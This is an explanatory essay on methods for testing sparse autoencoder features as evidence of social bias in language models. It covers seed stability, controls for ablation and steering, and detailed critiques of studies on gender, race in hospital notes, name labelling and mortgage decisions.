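An SAE starts from random weights, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, as Delisle and Tan's retrained SAEs did. A feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence for a claim about the language model.

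The usual check is to train several SAEs with different seeds, pair their features by the cosine similarity of their directions, and count the pairs above a threshold. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) did this with five SAEs of only 15 features each and found that, on average, 93.3% of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper contrasts this with the rate of about 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported for large SAEs, and says that features tend to match more often across smaller SAEs. Most bias studies search SAEs with thousands of features, so researchers can't assume the higher figure applies there.

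More seeds allow a finer measure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates each feature's probability of reappearing and separates the features that nearly always reappear from those that hardly ever do. It does this for SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features.

A model can contain information even when the SAE features that represent it are unstable. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), SAEs trained from three seeds had different individual features but gave nearly identical results when each was used as a whole. A stereotype might similarly be present in every run but divided among different features each time.

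Changing the size of the SAE can also split features, as it did with the "San Francisco" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. In a larger SAE, "women in caring roles" might become separate features for nurses, mothers and nannies, none of which points in quite the same direction as the original. Repeating the search on each new SAE, with the same texts and thresholds, is therefore better than looking only for the same direction. The researcher then checks whether any feature or small group of features shows the same interaction on held-out sentences.

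A feature that reappears every time an SAE is retrained may still be an artifact. For example, the feature for "she" is likely to be among the most stable in any SAE because the word is so common.

### What bias studies have used

None of the bias studies discussed so far appears to have tested a claimed bias feature using shuffled labels, SAEs trained on untrained models, partly random SAEs or knockoffs. SAEBench comes closest because it includes a model with random weights, but it uses that model to evaluate its measures, not to test a bias feature. Marks and colleagues ablated random features for comparison, and *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* compared its features with random directions.

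*Tracing Stereotypes* also tested its selected features on a second dataset, but it did not correct for multiple comparisons when it reported that ablation significantly reduced bias in 9.6% of Llama-Scope tests. If the threshold was the usual 0.05, chance alone would produce significant reductions in 2.5% of two-sided tests or 5% of one-sided tests. Between a quarter and a half of the significant results could then be false positives.

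Some of these checks take a lot of computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, and Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours for each version of their largest model. A shuffled-label test reuses activations the researcher has already stored, so it adds too little computing time to justify leaving it out.

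## What ablation and steering can and cannot show

Held-out texts, shuffled labels and partly random SAEs test the link between a text and a feature's activation. Ablation and steering test how that activation affects the model's output. A feature can be active on exactly the right sentences without affecting the answer, or it can change the answer for reasons unrelated to its label.

### What an intervention measures

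Suppose that ablating a feature lowers the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that" from 0.80 to 0.60. The feature then accounts for part of the model's preference for "she" on this prompt. But the result would be the same whether the feature represents women, nursing or the stereotype linking them, or helps the model choose any pronoun.

If ablating a feature doesn't change the probability, the feature could still be involved. It may have been inactive on the prompt, so that setting it to zero changed nothing. Researchers can check for this by recording its activation beforehand. Other features may also carry the same information. In the nurse and professor biographies, for example, ablating either the embedding features or the later ones had most of the effect of ablating both. Researchers can check for this overlap by ablating features in groups.

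Steering is also limited because setting an activation far above its normal range shows how the model behaves in a state it would otherwise never enter.

### Controls for an ablation

Four controls exclude the most common alternative explanations for a drop in measured bias.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ablate random features that are equally active | Removing anything of that size has the same effect |
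| Pass the activations through the SAE without ablating anything | The SAE's reconstruction error caused the change |
| Test unrelated abilities | The model got worse at everything |
| Test a task where knowledge of groups is legitimate | The model can no longer recognise the group |

The random features have to be equally active because most SAE features are inactive on any given token. If 100 of 16,384 features are active, then 100 features chosen at random will include 0.6 active ones on average. Ablating them will do almost nothing, so the effect of ablating any set of active features will look large by comparison. A fair control uses the same number of random features, active about as often and as strongly on the same texts, and repeats the draw many times.

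The second control is necessary because of a common shortcut. Some studies set a feature to zero and then give the model the SAE's new reconstruction instead of the original vector, x = x̂ + ε:

$$x' = \hat{x} - f_i(x)\,v_i = x - f_i(x)\,v_i - \varepsilon(x)$$

Some ablations set a feature to zero in the autoencoder's reconstruction and then replace the model's original activation with the result. This removes both the feature's contribution and the reconstruction error, meaning the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Suppose the probability of "she" is 0.80 normally, 0.66 when the model receives the complete reconstruction, and 0.60 after the ablation. Removing the feature then accounts for a drop of only 0.06, and the other 0.14 comes from losing the error. Researchers can avoid this problem by subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activation,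 which leaves the error in place.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that feature steering substantially lowered a model's performance even when it controlled the target behaviour, so tests of unrelated abilities matter. They also matter because a model that answers at random may look unbiased, since it favours no group.

The fourth control is more specific to bias. A translator needs to know whether "Maria" is probably a woman, and a model that has lost this knowledge could score well on a bias test for the wrong reason. In their work on steering, Goyal and Daumé similarly separate the effect on unrelated abilities from the effect on properties close to the target, and they also test whether the result holds for a different type of input. Their case study is about models that refuse harmless requests, but a bias study can use all three tests. It might measure general knowledge,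 then whether the model can tell the likely gender of a name, and then repeat the bias and name tests with differently worded prompts.

### Early steering experiments

Researchers began applying these interventions to social bias in 2024. In *Effectiveness of Sparse Autoencoder for understanding and removing gender bias in LLMs*, Hegde (2024) used SAEs to find components that contribute to gender bias and to reduce the bias without retraining the model.

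In October 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet affected the model, including its general ability. They varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which suggests that the damage depends more on the strength of the steering than on what a feature represents. In one published sample, with the gender bias awareness feature at a factor of 12, the model responded to a request to complete a sentence about a nurse with a rambling answer about elementary school teachers.

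The researchers therefore measured bias only between −5 and 5. Even in this range, the features' effects didn't always match their descriptions. One of the 29 features is active on text about immigrants taking jobs from native workers. Moving it from −5 to 5 changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 3.9%, while a feature for opposition to abortion raised it by 21.6%.

That result could mean that the abortion feature has a misleading label, or that the model connects the two political positions. An experiment with ordinary prompts somewhat supports the second explanation. When Durmus and colleagues told the model that it generally supported abortion rights, it chose the anti-immigration answer 16.3% of the time. When they told it that it generally opposed abortion, it did so 51.5% of the time. But the pattern wasn't consistent, because the share was 40.9% when the prompt expressed strong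 support for abortion rights.

The researchers picked the features by topic and report no results for random features, so it isn't clear how much an arbitrary feature would have changed the bias scores. They also estimated the model's preference on each question from only ten sampled answers, so some of the smaller changes could be noise.

### A race feature in hospital notes

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studied a race feature in two Gemma 2 models. Ahsan and Wallace trained a classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the SAE features active on the patient's hospital discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier had to use other cues for most patients.

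In each model, the most predictive feature is active on "African American". It is also active on conditions that are relatively common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison, which makes it a more interesting candidate than a feature that detects only the group. A two-by-two comparison would show whether it is more active on "cocaine" in a note about a Black patient than in the same note about a white patient. If it is equally active on both, it isn't an association feature in the strict sense, but it would still be troubling that the model uses one feature for an ethnic group and for illegal drugs.

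To test the feature's effect on the output, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

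The effect is large, but the comparison with white patients is weaker than it looks. The features for "white" came from later layers than the race feature, because the researchers found none in the middle layer that was active only on white as a race. The prompt made the models state the patient's race before answering, so a steered model often wrote "African American" and then answered with those words in its context. Adding those words to the notes without steering would show how much of the effect comes from the text. The steered models also received SAE reconstructions in place of their own activations, and the study reports neither a control that steers with a random feature nor a baseline for the reconstruction error.

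The ablation experiments had mixed results. In the simpler one, the models generated 500 short fictional case descriptions for each of three conditions. The table shows the percentage of patients in these descriptions who were Black.

| Condition | No intervention | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
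| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation lowered the share of Black patients in the stories more than the instruction did in all three cases. But Ahsan and Wallace had chosen conditions on which the feature is strongly active, which favours the method. They also treat a lower share as better without giving a target, so an ablation that removed every Black patient would have received the best score, even though two of the conditions are more common among Black patients.

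The harder experiment used real summaries of hospital stays and written pain-management cases, in versions that changed the patient's stated race and, in the pain cases, the patient's name. The models had to judge whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should get pain medication. Race affected the answers in all five combinations of task and model. The researchers ablated seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, and found no effect on the racial gap in three of the five. In the other two, the gap between Black and white patients, measured in the difference between "yes" and "no" scores, shrank by 0.05 from 0.51 and by 0.03 from 0.18. Ablating race features in five layers at once brought no clear improvement. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five combinations but over-corrected in the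 fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but mixed with clinical concepts in realistic ones. The first experiment's result may instead have come partly from the reconstruction error. A pass-through baseline on the invented cases would help distinguish these explanations.

### Name recognition as a control

Shan and Mueller included a task in which using knowledge about groups is legitimate. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and had it write a label after each word. For names, the labels were races or genders, and they counted how often the model's label matched the recorded one. Professions have no correct race or gender, so there they measured how one-sided the answers were. A successful intervention would make the answers about professions more even without lowering the accuracy on names.

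They measured one-sidedness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's answers with a reference distribution:

$$KL = \sum_c P(c) \log_2 \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Here P(c) is the share of answers that name group c, and R(c) is the reference share. For race, R is one quarter for each of the four groups. The divergence is 0 if the model names all four races equally often and log₂(1/0.25) = 2 if it labels every engineer Asian. For gender, the maximum is 1. The published values fit a base-2 logarithm. For education levels, the reference shares came from US employment statistics, because jobs differ in the qualifications they require.

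The researchers chose 100 features per layer in four ways. The attribution set contains the features with the largest estimated influence on the label the model is about to write, and the correlation set contains those whose activations varied most closely with the demographic label. The researchers estimated influence with integrated gradients, which average the slope of the output as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. The third set contains the features in both of these sets, and the fourth contains those only in the attribution set.

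Attribution and correlation can select completely different features. A feature equally active on every line of the list has no correlation with any race, but it could have a large influence on what the model writes next. A feature active only on Hispanic names correlates well with the label even if it has no effect on the model's output. Attribution is therefore better than correlation at finding features that affect the answer, but worse at finding features specific to a group.

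The table gives the results of ablating features that the researchers had selected on the name tasks.

| Features ablated | Accuracy on names | KL for professions | Change in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race:** none | 94.9% | 0.910 | |
| Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | +23.6% |
| On both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 | +96.0% |
| Attribution only | 93.1% | 0.615 | −32.4% |
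| **Gender:** none | 87.3% | 0.686 | |
| Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | −4.4% |
| On both lists | 87.5% | 0.688 | +0.3% |
| Attribution only | 88.1% | 0.638 | −7.0% |

For race, ablating attribution features lowered the measured bias by 34.2% and name accuracy by a relative 2.1%. For gender, it lowered the bias by 6.1% and raised name accuracy by 0.8%. For education, however, ablating attribution features raised the divergence from 1.692 to 2.969, an increase of 75.5%, while ablating correlation features lowered it by 30.7%. After the attribution ablation, the model answered "Bachelor" for every teacher and developer, whereas before it had also given some master's degrees.

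The most surprising result is in the third row for race, where ablating features that both track the group and influence the answer nearly doubled the measured bias. These features would seem to be the best candidates for bias features. Either they were helping to keep the answers balanced, or removing them damaged the model. Damage is plausible because, across all tasks, this kind of ablation changed the number of usable answers by more than a quarter for 21% of professions, compared with about 2% for attribution.

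### How many answers changed

The gender result is based on only 328 answers, eight for each of 41 professions. Shan and Mueller report that nearly every profession kept the same divergence after the ablation, with exceptions such as cook (−0.59), CEO (−0.54) and supervisor (−0.54).

If all eight answers for CEO were "male", the divergence was 1. Changing a single answer to "female" gives

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\frac{7/8}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\frac{1/8}{1/2} \approx 0.46$$

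That is a drop of 0.54, the same as the published change. The drop of 0.59 for cook matches one changed answer out of seven. The three drops total 1.67, nearly all of the 1.72 needed for an average reduction of 0.042 over 41 professions. The 6.1% reduction could therefore come from about three changed answers, which is too few to show that the ablation reduced gender bias.

The race result is more robust. Its average reduction implies a total drop in divergence of about 12.8, and several professions contributed to it, including sheriff (−1.45), engineer (−1.27), cashier (−1.09) and developer (−0.99). Divergence rose for others, such as janitor (+0.36) and carpenter (+0.26).

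### A proxy for bias or a disrupted task

Shan and Mueller looked up what the most influential features respond to and found that none of the five they describe responds to group terms. The five respond to numbers and time periods, dates and numeric details, programming syntax, technical terms about algorithms, and elements of code.

In their interpretation, bias works through a proxy: the model learned from its training text to associate formal and technical language with competence, and competence with particular groups. Removing the features would then break these associations but leave the model's knowledge of names intact. The large reductions for engineers and developers and the increases for janitors and carpenters fit this account, but the results for sheriffs and cashiers fit it less well.

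Alternatively, the ablation may have disrupted the task. The prompts contain a list of words and strict instructions about dashes, line breaks and output order, which look rather like code, and no formal prose about anyone. Features for code and technical formatting could be active on every line of such a prompt, whatever the profession, and attribution would select them because they influence the next word. Removing these structural features could make the model's choice of race closer to random, which would count as less bias because the reference is an even split.

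Some of the results support this second reading. Although the researchers chose the race features for their influence on name labels, ablating them hardly affected the model's accuracy on names. In most layers, the top 100 features accounted for 75–85% of the total estimated influence. If the model depended on those features to recognise race, accuracy should have fallen much further. Perhaps other features took over, or the gradient method overestimated their influence. (The ranking ignores whether an influence is helpful or harmful, so the two could also have cancelled out.)

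Changing the format also reversed the result. When the label had to come before the word instead of after it, every ablation raised racial bias and lowered name accuracy. A stereotype about engineers should not depend on whether the race appears before or after a dash, although a model may well use different features to produce it in each format.

The name control is evidence against a general breakdown, because the model could still use the list to give the right label more than nine times out of ten. The quality of the text supports this too. Attribution ablations raised perplexity, a measure of how unusual the output looks to another language model, by 30% on average, but the race ablation with the 34.2% reduction raised it by only 3.4%. Still, a small disturbance could change the race the model assigns to "cashier" much more than it changes name recognition, because recognising a name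 is easy and has a recorded answer, while "cashier" has no recorded race.

The best evidence that ablation does more than disrupt the model comes from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that test whether a model can identify which person a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the majority gender of the occupation. Ablating attribution features for gender and profession raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480, calculated from the published totals, fell from about 83.0% to 82.3%. General disruption would not be expected to improve accuracy specifically on the sentences where relying on a stereotype leads to the wrong answer.

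But the choice of features made little difference. Ablating any of the four sets raised accuracy on the 240 sentences to between 78.3% and 79.6%. Two of those sets have no features in common, because one contains the attribution features on the correlation list and the other contains the rest. These two sets might carry the same information, or the improvement might come from something all four ablations share, such as the SAE's reconstruction error.

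Shan and Mueller report no ablation of random features and no pass-through baseline, so their results can't settle the question. Both controls would be easy to add. A third control would have the model assign a colour to each profession. If ablation makes the colour assignments as mixed as the race assignments, it has weakened the model's preferences in general. Comparing the features' activations on "engineer" and "janitor" would also help, because a proxy for competence has to differ between the two words, while a feature for list formatting need not.

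### Credit decisions with no race feature

The opposite problem is that an intervention can reveal an effect that no SAE feature explains. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary study from May 2026 by Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England, found this in a test of mortgage decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications with identical finances, one with a name associated with Black Americans and one with a name associated with white Americans. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.1% of the first group and 27.3% of the second. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, and the approvals in those pairs were split almost evenly between the two groups, so a test of the model's answers would find no bias.

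The researchers then averaged the difference between the activation vectors of the two applications in each pair. They added multiples of this average difference to the model's activations on 32 approved applications with white-associated names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the average difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials.

Steering with 40 times the average difference is far outside the normal range. The average difference is about 1% as large as the activation vector, so the steering added about 40% of the vector's size. The result shows that the direction can affect credit decisions, but it doesn't show that a name does so in ordinary use. The equal approval rates suggest that a name doesn't affect them.

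As a placebo, the researchers repeated the steering with average differences between names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions changed. These differences were much smaller, and the paper doesn't report scaling them up to the length of the original vector, so the placebo may have had less effect only because its vectors were shorter. Steering in reverse is a better comparison because the two vectors have the same length. The paper reports that reverse steering had minimal effects, which suggests that the vector's direction mattered as well as its size. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, decisions about applicants with Black-associated names were instead the easier ones to change. One shared stereotype about race and credit would not explain both models' results.

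Prompts provide evidence that doesn't depend on altering activations. The researchers had a second language model search for instructions that would produce a racial gap without openly asking for one. The most effective instruction made an applicant's name one of the signs of social credibility. With this instruction, on 500 new pairs, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with white-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. The gaps in the other three runs ranged from about 2 to 22 points. So the model can use the racial associations of names in its decisions, even though it didn't do so with the standard prompt.

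This was not visible in the SAEs. In the four layers the researchers examined, some features differed between the two groups after partialling out the financial details and the county, but none of the top-ranked ones had a meaning related to race. Someone who had only searched the SAEs for a race feature could have concluded that the model ignores race, so the absence of such a feature is not evidence that a model is unbiased.

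Work on individual neurons makes it plausible that the information is spread over many features, as the paper suggests. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found neurons associated with race and ethnicity in three other models and reversed those neurons' contributions. This changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained. They attribute the remaining bias to information distributed across many units.

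The labels could also be misleading. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature with the published description "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active in hospital notes about heart valve replacement. A feature with an equally unhelpful label might distinguish racially associated names in mortgage applications.

A further experiment could narrow this down. The average difference μ between the two groups has one part that the SAE reconstructs and one part that it leaves in the error:

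$$\mu = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, v_i + \Delta\varepsilon$$

Here Δf_i is the average difference in feature i's activation, and Δε is the average difference in the error. Researchers could scale both parts to the same length and steer with each separately. If the first part changes the decisions, the SAE captured the information, and the remaining task is to find which features carry it. If only the second part does, the information is in the error term, and searching the features could not have found it.
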